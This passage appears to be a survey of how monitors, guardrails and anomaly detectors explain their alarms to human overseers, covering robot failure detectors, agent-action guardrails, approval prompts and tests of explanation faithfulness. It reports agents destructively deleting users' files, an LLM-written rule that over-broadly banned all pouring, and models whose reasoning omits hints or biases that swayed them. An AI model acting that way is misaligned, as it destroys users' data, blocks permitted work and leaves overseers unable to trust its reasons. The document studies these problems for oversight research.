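Feng showed several forms of explanation for the water-tank reading to 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work, for example to maintain equipment or detect network intrusions. They ranked the forms by usefulness, and 24 of them put Feng's rules first. These were the average ranks:

| Form of explanation | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Feng's rules | 1.4 |
| Anchors | 2.3 |
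| LIME weights | 3.8 |
| SHAP weights | 4.1 |
| Plain weights | 4.1 |
| List of abnormal sensors | 5.3 |

Participants said the rules were easier to understand and gave concrete information about the suspected sensor. They use such systems regularly, so their preference is worth taking seriously when designing a display.

But Feng told the participants to assume that every explanation was accurate, so the study measured which explanations they preferred, not whether they could find a fault or notice that a rule blamed the wrong part. In Feng's other tests, the rules missed about a third of the altered features. When that happens, a clear instruction to check the valve could send an overseer to the wrong place faster than a vague set of weights would. The participants also saw only one example, in which the rule matched an obvious physical danger, and many rules that software finds in data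 have no obvious physical meaning.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Many recent anomaly detectors monitor robots controlled by learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and often a written instruction into movements. Designers can't easily write a rule for every way such a robot might drop a cup or fold a rope badly, so the detectors compare each run with successful ones.

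Some detectors give almost no reason for an alarm. Römer and colleagues' two scores indicate that the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's next actions are uncertain, but not what is unfamiliar. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the robot's planned actions, checking how large they are and how well each plan agrees with the previous one. It raises alarms before a failure becomes visible, which gives the overseer more time to respond. But an overseer who checks the robot at that moment will see nothing wrong and may dismiss a true alarm as false.

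With other detectors, the overseer can infer the reason for an alarm from what the detector measures. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses a statistical test to detect erratic movements and a vision-language model to detect lack of progress, so the overseer can at least learn which of the two problems occurred. The detector in *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) monitors relationships such as the one between the gripper and an object, which makes it less sensitive to harmless changes elsewhere in the scene. Its balanced accuracy was 73.4% on three real tasks. *FRAMES* (2026) describes a monitor for humanoid robots that can detect from camera images when the robot has picked up the wrong object, but it makes mistakes when the images don't clearly show whether the robot is touching something.

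Darwish and colleagues' monitor could name the objects involved. In one simulated run, the robot should have been attending to a bowl and a drawer, but from the fourth second it attended to a plate instead. The monitor stopped it at five seconds, which avoided 15 seconds of handling the wrong object. Some of the monitor's false alarms occurred because the robot turned its attention to the right object a second earlier than in the reference run. An explanation that reported this shift would be accurate, but the shift would give the overseer no reason to worry.

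*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in giving reasons for an alarm. Its detector, MIND, breaks the policy's internal activity into features and names those that reliably coincide with a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". The failure score is a weighted sum, so MIND can calculate exactly how much each named feature contributed. Suppose a gripper closes just short of a bowl. If "closing next" is active while "near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy chose to close the gripper too early. Someone watching the robot couldn't distinguish this from an error in locating the bowl.

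A language model then turns the record of these features into a short note. In tests with one policy, 85 to 89% of the model's answers about the run matched the record, but the note named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of named features. A note could therefore mostly agree with the detector's data and still give an overseer the wrong diagnosis.

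The published detection rates come from different robots and tasks, so they don't show which detector is best:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, five tasks | 91% | 35% |
| Darwish and colleagues, four simulated policies | 87–100% | 3–5% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, one simulated policy | 99% | 3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, real robot at a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
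| *FRAMES*, humanoid robot | 48 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Even the lower false-alarm rates may be too high for some uses, especially where failures are rare. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens if every alarm stops a simulated robot and restarts its task. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately could flag only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before the needless restarts wasted more time than the early stops saved. The calculation assumes that a failure only wastes time and requires another attempt. If a failure could injure someone or break something expensive, more false alarms would be acceptable.

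They also restarted simulated runs from earlier moments to test whether the robot could still recover. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. Allowing a scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34, but under other conditions the same movement reduced the robot's chances. An overseer who knows what is unusual about a run therefore still can't tell from that whether to stop the robot, help it or leave it alone.

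## Explaining blocked actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command" or "send this email". The program around the model, called the harness, carries them out. Since every action exists as text before it takes effect, a guardrail can check it first.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent finds a folder named "old_results" and proposes the command "rm -r old_results", which would permanently delete the folder. A script can recreate most of the files, but the folder also holds the only copy of some measurements. The guardrail receives the task, the state (here, whatever it can read of the disk) and the proposed command. It can pass the command to the harness, block it, or hold it until someone checks it.

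Three kinds of guardrail might all stop this command, but they would give different reasons:

| Guardrail | Reason it could give |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "Commands that delete files need approval. This command contains 'rm'." |
| Trained classifier | "Immediate hazard 0.91, limit 0.85." |
| Language model that writes a rationale | "The folder contains measurements with no other copy. Freeing up space doesn't require deleting them." |

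The rule's reason is certainly true, but it would be the same for a folder of temporary files. The classifier gives numbers without any reference to the measurements. Only the language model's reason would show the researcher what could be lost, provided that the model checked for other copies rather than assuming there were none. The wording doesn't reveal whether it checked, and separate tests are needed to determine whether such a rationale reflects what produced the verdict.

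### Written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing guardrail rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the folder example, the trigger would be that the agent is about to run code, and the check would be whether the command is destructive. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider. The rule can also serve as the explanation, since anyone who can read it knows exactly why it fired.

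In a test with risky programming requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. The share flagged rises to about 91% without two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The rules required a user to inspect each flagged program. Wang and colleagues played this user and let 58 programs through as harmless, approving every flagged program in four categories and none in the others. The test shows that the rules fire when they should, but not whether an ordinary user could tell the harmless programs from the dangerous ones. It also didn't cover deletions of sensitive files, because the agent refused all 30 of those requests.

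*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a rule-based guardrail that lists the rules an action triggered and the categories of risk, and can suggest a safer command. For example, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer modify a file, the guardrail suggests a setting that lets only the owner modify it. For the folder "old_results", a useful suggestion would be to move it to the recycle bin.

Yang's guardrail gives the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios but the right level of risk in only 73.7%. An overseer should therefore not rely much on a "high risk" label, even when the verdict is correct. The guardrail also sends actions to human review when its software fails, for instance when it can't reach the language model it uses for unclear cases. This is a sensible precaution, but the message should include the fact that the check failed, or the overseer will look for a danger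 that the guardrail hasn't detected.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. For code, these rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases. Some of the misses involved important system files that weren't listed in the examples given to o1. For a household robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. If this rule blocked the robot, the explanation "pouring is forbidden" would be clear and accurate, but the overseer would have to realize that the rule itself was wrong.

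### The probability of an unsafe outcome

Some actions, unlike deleting a folder, become dangerous only through what the agent does next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, estimates this risk from records of the agent's earlier runs. A person chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The software counts how often the agent moved from each combination of facts to each other one, and converts the counts into probabilities. It uses these to compute the chance that the agent will stay safe from now on, and raises an alert when that chance falls below a threshold. Like the risk estimates in *xSRL*, this one assumes that the agent will keep behaving as usual.

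The method could apply to the researcher's laptop as follows. In 30 recorded clean-ups of folders without a backup, the agent deleted irreplaceable files 3 times, made a backup first 12 times and deleted only temporary files 15 times. The plain estimate of the probability of staying safe is 27/30, or exactly 0.9, which would not trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.9. But the software adds one imaginary observation to every possible outcome, so that rare events don't get a probability of zero. The estimate becomes 29/33, or about 0.88, and the alert goes off. An overseer who saw "88% safe, limit 90%" couldn't tell that this correction had caused the alert.

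The alert has three fields: the rule that may be broken, the current state, and the evidence, which consists of the step that triggered the alert and that step's probability. In the paper's example, a robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. The software adds the alert to the agent's prompt, and the agent decides what to do next.

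The ProbGuard team tested this on simulated household tasks and compared it with simply stopping the agent:

| Response to an alert | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Explain the risk to the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Explaining the risk gave better results on both measures than stopping at the looser threshold. This is good evidence that feedback can help an agent avoid harm and still finish its work. But no runs tested a warning without the three fields, so it's unclear which part of the feedback helped. The agent might have done as well with only an instruction to think again.

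The probabilities are too rough for an overseer to take literally. ProbGuard used 30 runs per task, although its own formula requires at least 530 in the household tests. Even 530 runs would only guarantee an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth, a margin larger than the gap between 0.86 and 0.9. In tests with a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms. The false-alarm rate on safe drives was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, which means the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 70% at some point in every safe drive.

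### Pass, hold or block

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-chosen facts with a trained neural network. The network keeps a compact numerical summary of the agent's actions so far, predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, and computes two scores. One estimates whether the action is hazardous in itself, and the other whether the actions so far are building up to a hazard. The guardrail blocks the action if the first score is too high, holds it if a combined score is too high, and otherwise lets it pass.

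A hold can come from several weak signals. The combined score uses the immediate hazard, a long-running average of the build-up score and an average over the latest steps. If these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and count equally at full weight, the combined score is:

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.79

With a limit of 0.75, the guardrail would hold the action even though no single score was above 0.5. A faithful explanation would have to attribute the hold to several slightly suspicious things rather than to any particular problem.

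The guardrail writes no explanations, though its early warnings need them most. On the test set for slow-building risks, it intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. If the guardrail stopped the agent at the second step, the overseer might see only a hold on moving a file between folders, which looks like routine work.

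In return, the guardrail is fast. These are results for three guardrails on the same four test sets:

| Guardrail | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 74–96% | 4–29% | 0.02–0.03 seconds |
| AgentDoG-1.5, a language model trained as a guardrail | 25–77% | 1–59% | 0.8–1.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent, which reasons with a language model | 44–89% | 4–67% | 5–7 seconds |

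DreamGuard's best results, catching 96% of unsafe runs and flagging 4% of safe ones, come from the benchmark that supplied its training data. On another benchmark it flagged 29% of safe runs, and it would not help an overseer recognize these false alarms. One remedy would be to have the fast classifier check every action and a slower language model explain only those the classifier stops, but the language model would then be explaining a verdict it had not produced.

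### A verdict with short feedback

In *OSGuard*, a language-model guardrail gives a short reason when it blocks an action, and the agent can then revise its proposal up to twice. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right label (allowed, unrelated or unsafe) for 79.9% of 324 actions.

Gemini did much worse on actions from tasks that resemble the researcher's folder, with an accuracy of 50%. In these tasks, *OSGuard* leaves an ordinary instruction unchanged but adds something to the computer that a careless agent would damage. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history. Deleting everything completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep. Without a guardrail, the agent's worst results were on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something.

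The guardrail had little effect on whole tasks. The agent caused damage in 37.8% of 45 tasks without it and 33.3% with it. The feedback turned one harmful run into a safe one, while the guardrail halted another harmful run and one that had previously been safe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The main difficulty was recognizing danger, which a guardrail must do before it can give a reason for intervening.

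### Feedback for the agent and reasons for the overseer

An agent and an overseer need different things from an explanation. For the agent, "Don't delete old_results. Move it to the recycle bin" may be enough, because it can propose another action without being convinced that the guardrail is right. The overseer has to decide whether the guardrail is right, and the instruction alone doesn't help with that. A researcher overseeing the agent would need to know which files are irreplaceable, how the guardrail established that there is no other copy, and what would happen if the agent left the folder alone.

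Explanations for an agent and explanations for a human overseer also need different tests. Feedback to an agent works if the agent then finishes the task safely, which researchers can measure automatically over hundreds of runs. An explanation for an overseer works if the person approves harmless actions and rejects harmful ones, even when the guardrail is wrong, and measuring that requires experiments with people.

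*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails whose explanations go to both the agent and a person. A guardrail first sends the agent a correction, such as "Missing required parameter user_id". If the agent hasn't fixed the problem after a set number of attempts, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the complete history and all the feedback so far. The guardrails recovered 19.9% of failed runs and had a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These figures describe how well the agents responded to corrections and don't cover what people did with the alerts.

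Sending a reviewer the complete history is also debatable. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, doubt that someone facing "a wall of context under time pressure" provides meaningful oversight. They argue that human approval works when a policy asks for it selectively and shows the reviewer the relevant context. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. However, a guardrail that has misinterpreted the situation will probably select the wrong context. A short reason with a link to the full record would let the reviewer check for this.

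The evaluations so far have mostly tested the agent's side, or neither:

| System | Who gets the reason | What the evaluation tested |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | User or agent, depending on the rule | Whether rules fired; the developers acted as the user |
| ProbGuard | Agent | Whether the agent then avoided harm and finished |
| *OSGuard* | Agent | Whether labels were right and tasks ended safely |
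| DreamGuard, by Lin and colleagues | Nobody | Detection, false alarms, speed and tasks completed |
| Guardrails by Naik and colleagues | Agent first, then a person | Whether the agent recovered |

### Approval prompts that show only a command

People already review agents' actions every day through the approval prompts of coding assistants. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could recover.

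User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts (a form of reviewer fatigue). In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports belong to both groups.

One such prompt came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it, searched it for the old and new words and suppressed an error, although the actual change would have fitted on a single line. The prompt also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite any file the agent has access to. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, means approving whatever code the file contains, even though the command looks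 like a routine installation.

In the researcher's case, a prompt could show either of these:

- **The command:** "Allow rm -r old_results?"
- **The effect:** "Permanently delete 2,140 files. 12 of them have no other copy, including measurements.csv."

The second prompt doesn't need a rationale. The researcher can check the effect on the disk, and knowing it is probably enough for a good decision.

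The reports can't show how often poor prompts cause damage, because they include only cases that someone noticed and published, and nobody knows how many prompts users answered correctly. Deciding whether a prompt "contributed" also takes judgement. An agent labelled the reports, and Zhong and colleagues reviewed its labels by hand. The benefit of better wording seems limited, because in the 80 reports where the user had turned prompts off, a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had kept the user from turning them off.

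Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the disk that holds back every change until the user accepts it. After each command, the agent sees which files the command changed and can undo the changes. At the end, the user reviews one list of changes instead of approving each command. The user still has to approve sensitive reads in advance, because reading a password can't be undone.

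In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that saw the effects noticed and reversed the damage in 8. This result again measures how agents, rather than users, respond to what they read. In the other 3 tasks, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the task. They remained on the list for the user to reject, but users are most likely to accept changes that look like part of the task. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

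### Finding the choices a person should check

A list of changed files doesn't show which of the changes matter. An agent may make hundreds of choices in a long task, and most of them need no attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduce AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors that report to a person. The monitor has to pick out the choices that a user should verify, and point to the evidence for each. It has three parts with 100 software tasks each:

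- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a task description. The monitor has to notice where the program settles something that the remaining description leaves open, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** changes five behaviours of a program so that they contradict the description, while all existing tests still pass. For example, the program may accept answers with a similar meaning where the description demands an exact match.
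- **FeedbackTrace** uses real conversations in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the choice that provoked it.

In one FeedbackTrace example, which resembles the case of the researcher's folder, an agent cleans up after a session in a way that risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. A good report would identify the deletion, cite the few steps in the record that prove it, list what would be lost, and prompt the user to confirm.

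Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They also tried giving the models an organized version of the record, which groups each request with the actions and responses that followed and keeps links to the original text. This helped in most cases. The best scores that any model reached with it, on scales from 0 to 1, were:

| Part | Identifying the choice | Locating the evidence |
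|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SilentSwap | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.52 | 0.61 |

FeedbackTrace's evidence score gives a monitor full credit for a task if it cites at least one of the right passages. Even with this lenient scoring, the best monitors cited none of them in 39 of 100 tasks. For three of the models working from the original record, the average score fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of the records to 0.42 on the longest third, where an overseer would most need the help. Finding evidence and understanding it were also separate skills, since some models found more of the right passages with the organized record but described the choice slightly less well.

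AgentMonBench fits an overseer's needs better than the guardrail tests do, because it gives credit for evidence that a person can check. But fixed formulas and two language models score each report against a reference answer that people had reviewed, and nobody measured whether users who read the reports made better decisions. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which Codex told the user about a problem only when their review tool was added. In one, a test of an online service had passed only because the program reused a stored response and never contacted the service. These five chosen cases show what such a monitor can do, but not how often it would succeed.

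The FeedbackTrace tasks also depend on users noticing something to object to. If the agent had deleted the measurements and the researcher hadn't noticed until a year later, the conversation would contain no complaint, and the case could not have entered the benchmark.

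## Checking that an explanation is faithful

An explanation that reads well can still have any of three faults:

1. It misstates what the monitor did. For example, a guardrail blocks a command because the text contains "rm", but writes that it was protecting irreplaceable measurements.
2. It reports the monitor correctly, but the rule, the world model or a sensor is wrong.
3. It is true but omits something the overseer needs, like the proof that cited sensor b and left out the silent sensor c.

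Only the first fault makes an explanation unfaithful, but the other two can harm an overseer just as much. A test for one fault usually won't detect the others.

### Changing the cited fact

When a verdict comes with a formal proof, an independent checker can test for the first fault, and WhyMon has a mode that prints the checker's result with every explanation. Most explanations aren't proofs, so designers can instead change the cited fact, rerun the monitor and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a shield blocks "keep speed" and its explanation cites an object less than five metres away. If designers move the object to six metres in the shield's input, the shield should permit the action.

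The reverse test changes something that shouldn't matter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies language models that rank summaries, calls a model cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue affects neither its decision nor its explanation. On the researcher's laptop, designers could add a comment to the deletion command stating that a colleague has approved it. If the comment leads the guardrail to allow the command, but the rationale mentions only disk space, the rationale misstates why the guardrail allowed it.

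Models often do poorly on such tests. *JPO* (2026) presents a language model that predicts criminal judgments. Lawyers working with its developers changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The model's output changed in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 61% for a version with simpler training and 43% for the original model. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests explanations of money-laundering alerts by removing the evidence they cite and checking which changes would reverse the decision. Its best system scored 0.76 on the first test and 0.58 on the second.

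An average can also hide bad explanations. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), masking the part of an image that a model had relied on made its probability estimates worse on average over 77 cases. This is evidence that the cited regions mattered in general, but any single explanation could still be wrong. The software in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests them by editing the state. Its instructions include a warning that SHAP weights can be noisy and are not enough on their own to support a causal claim.

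Even a successful test may not show which fact to act on. In the water-tank data, opening the valve lowers the alarm's score from 1.1 to 0.1, and switching off the pump instead lowers it to 0.2, so the closed valve and the running pump both contributed to the alarm.

### A faithful explanation on a wet road

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 12 metres away, and the overseer asks why the shield hasn't intervened. The shield's world model assumes that the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

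10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

This is less than 12 metres, so the shield outputs "Braking still stops the car in time." But the road is wet and the brakes can achieve only 2.5 m/s², so the real stopping distance is 20 metres. Even if the car brakes immediately, it will hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

The explanation is false, even though it is faithful to the monitor. It also passes the test of changing the cited fact, since the shield would brake if the obstacle were 9 metres away. A proof checker would accept the calculation too, because the calculation takes the 5 m/s² as a premise. Rieder and colleagues' decision trees reproduce the shield's mistakes, so they would repeat this one.

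An overseer can spot the error from the explanation only if it states the assumption, such as "Braking stops the car in 10 metres on a dry road." An overseer who sees rain then has a reason to intervene. The shield could also display the deceleration needed to stop within 12 metres, which is at least 10² / (2 × 12), or about 4.2 m/s². Few drivers would know whether their brakes can achieve that in the rain, but an engineer would. A world model contains too many assumptions to display them all, so it makes sense to choose those where a realistic change would reverse the verdict.

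Designers can look for such errors by comparing the model's predictions with logged outcomes. The model predicts a speed of 5 m/s after one second of full braking, but the logged speed would be 7.5 m/s. By then it would be too late in this emergency, because the car would need 11.25 metres to stop and have only 3.25 left. The evidence has to come from earlier hard braking on wet roads, by this car or similar cars. Gentle braking would not reveal the error, because the car can slow down gently on either surface.

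Predicted probabilities take more data to check. If the model gives braking a 2% chance of leading to a high-risk state, that state should follow about 20 times in 1,000 similar cases. If it follows 60 times, the model is almost certainly wrong. The log contains no outcomes for the actions the shield blocked, so designers can test the claim that keeping speed would have caused a crash only with records from unshielded driving or in a simulator that doesn't repeat the model's mistake.

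### Verdicts with a trivial reason

The rule itself may also be wrong, and one sign of this is a vacuous verdict, meaning that the rule holds or fails for a trivial reason. Take the rule:

always (obstacle within 12 metres → car brakes)

An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. The rule "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes" therefore holds for the whole drive if the monitor never registers an obstacle, even if the car never brakes. The road may have been empty, but the camera may also have failed, or an engineer may have misspelled the name of the obstacle event in the rule. Lima and colleagues note that this kind of truth, called vacuity, often indicates a problem with the specification.

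To test for it, designers can replace the second half of the rule with "false" and rerun the monitor on the same trace. If the altered rule still holds, the first half was never true, and braking played no part in the original verdict. One such result on a quiet road is harmless, but the same result after a month of city traffic almost certainly means something is broken.

Violations can be trivial too. Suppose a rule requires that a door has stayed locked since a guard checked it between one and two hours ago. When the monitor starts, its trace contains no events from that period, so the rule fails. If the monitor restarts every night, it will report a violation every night, even if the guard never misses a check. An explanation is useful here because the proof shows that the required period lies before the start of the trace.

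Vacuous satisfactions are easier to overlook. WhyMon has a "light" mode for finding violations, which drops explanations that contain only satisfactions and shortens the other proofs of satisfaction to "true". This leaves less to read but hides why a rule was satisfied, so the full output is better for testing a new rule.

### Finding what a true explanation omits

Designers can check an explanation for omissions by repairing everything it cites as missing or wrong, one item at a time, and rerunning the monitor. In the six-event trace, restoring b at points 3 and 4 leaves the verdict unchanged, but the monitor's next proof must cite c. Restoring c at the same points then satisfies the rule.

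A verdict can survive a change even if the explanation was true. In this example, the proof citing b was valid, but a second sufficient reason remained after the repair. With a formal monitor, the checker can distinguish this case from a misstatement. This is much harder with a language model, because a new rationale may be no more faithful than the old one. Repairs also can't determine which omissions matter to an overseer, which requires tests on people.

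### How often language models report what influenced them

Researchers usually can't directly observe what caused a language model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

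*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answers, and 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own previous answer.

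The figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and different grading may explain the difference. Grading the same answers with a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

For overseers, the most important difference may be between the reasoning and the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. An overseer who receives only a short reason may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its full reasoning.

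Newer models still have this problem. A replication by Redwood Research, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. All 30 were less faithful when the hint was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the models sometimes answered correctly without the hint. A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence that the stated reason is faithful. The newest GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but comparisons with older models are unreliable because companies now release only summaries of such models' reasoning.

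Anthropic reports that the reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 "is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is compatible with the hint experiments, because a model's reasoning can accurately indicate what it will do next and still omit something that influenced the decision.

### What this means for a guardrail's rationale

These percentages cover only answers that a planted hint changed, so they don't measure how often guardrail rationales are false. Nobody knows how often a similar influence decides a guardrail's verdict. The experiments do show that a fluent rationale can omit the deciding influence, and that this happens in many different models.

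A guardrail also gets much of its information from files and tool results, where omissions seem to be more common. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, put identical information about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. All 15 models were less likely to disclose that they were tailoring their answer when the information came from the tool. The share of responses that followed the preference without disclosing it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because responses disclosed the tailoring less often when the information came from the user's message.

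Language models that judge texts are a closer match to guardrails, which are also judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached irrelevant details, such as an author's age or education, to the texts being compared. The details shifted verdicts by about 23% on average for creative writing and 18% for factual answers, but the judges' rationales mentioned them only about 2% and 10% of the time. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), no rationale gave the planted detail as a reason.

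There is less evidence from guardrails themselves. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that guardrails that write out their reasoning generally come without an analysis of whether that reasoning is faithful. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides some evidence on small guardrails that screen chat messages. When a guardrail regenerated its reasoning several times, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A simple classifier that predicted the verdict from the guardrail's internal activity was also as confident near the start of the reasoning as at the end. Na concludes that such a guardrail mostly decides first and justifies the decision afterwards.

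Sound reasoning could also explain the first result, because it would reach the same verdict each time. Together, though, the two results are good evidence that the written reasoning contributes little to the verdict. A justification written afterwards may still give the correct reasons, but the overseer has no guarantee that it does. The finding may not apply to a guardrail that has to search a disk for other copies of a file, and Na expects reasoning to matter more in tasks with several steps.

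Sometimes the rationale contradicts the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails that identify a danger and then label the text safe, or the reverse. It scores whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the rationale. These checks are useful, but a rationale can pass both without giving the real reason for the verdict. For example, the rationale from the guardrail that reacted to "rm" but wrote about measurements would pass if the measurements existed.

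The training method may encourage this. Wang, Chu and colleagues train their guardrail on rationales written by a second model that had been given the correct verdict. *JPO* reports that, in early experiments, a model given the verdict tended to start from it and argue backwards. Requiring the rationale-writing model to reason from the facts to the verdict made the trained model respond more consistently to edited facts.

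Safer behavior after a warning doesn't establish that the warning's reasons are true. ProbGuard's warnings made agents safer, but its tests couldn't show which part of the warning helped. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) replaced a guardrail's predictions with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by 3.46 points, while its task completion fell by 10.49. So a warning can make an agent more cautious even if its content is irrelevant.

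A plausible rationale can mislead a language model that is asked to check it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which 14 models rejected it by about 13 percentage points on average. A checker should therefore assess the action before it sees the rationale. Rerunning the guardrail with changed facts tests faithfulness better than asking whether the rationale sounds right.

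### What designers can certify

The four kinds of monitor allow very different guarantees about their reasons:

| Monitor | What designers can certify | What they can't certify from the monitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker that outputs proofs | The recorded events establish the verdict under the rule | That the log is accurate, the rule is the intended one, or the proof includes the fault to repair |
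| Shield with an explicit world model | The risks and permitted actions follow from the model and threshold | That the model matches the world, or what a blocked action would really have done |
| Anomaly detector | The score passed the threshold and, for a simple weighted sum, how much each feature added | That the situation is dangerous, or that a separately generated rule or description reflects the detector |
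| Guardrail that runs on a language model | Which action and context it received, which verdict it gave, and whether the passages it quotes exist | That the written rationale produced the verdict |

A language-model guardrail can still give the overseer dependable information, such as the number of files a command would delete, if ordinary software computes it. That information is useful however the model reached its verdict.

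## How people respond to alarms

An accurate monitor can still give mostly false alarms, because real hazards are rare. Most of its explanations will then be about safe steps.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are hazardous. A monitor catches 95% of the hazards and wrongly flags 2% of the safe steps. On average, the result is:

| | Real hazard | No hazard | Total |
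|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |

Only 4.5% of the alarms are true (the positive predictive value), while 99.995% of the steps without an alarm are safe (the negative predictive value).

Catching every hazard would raise the share of true alarms only to 4.8%. To make half of the alarms true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 steps were hazardous, though, 84% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A test set with many failures can therefore make a monitor look far more dependable than it will seem to an overseer. For example, the robot failure detector by Ahmed and colleagues caught 99% of failures in simulation and flagged 3% of successful runs. If one run in a thousand failed, about 3% of its alarms would be true.

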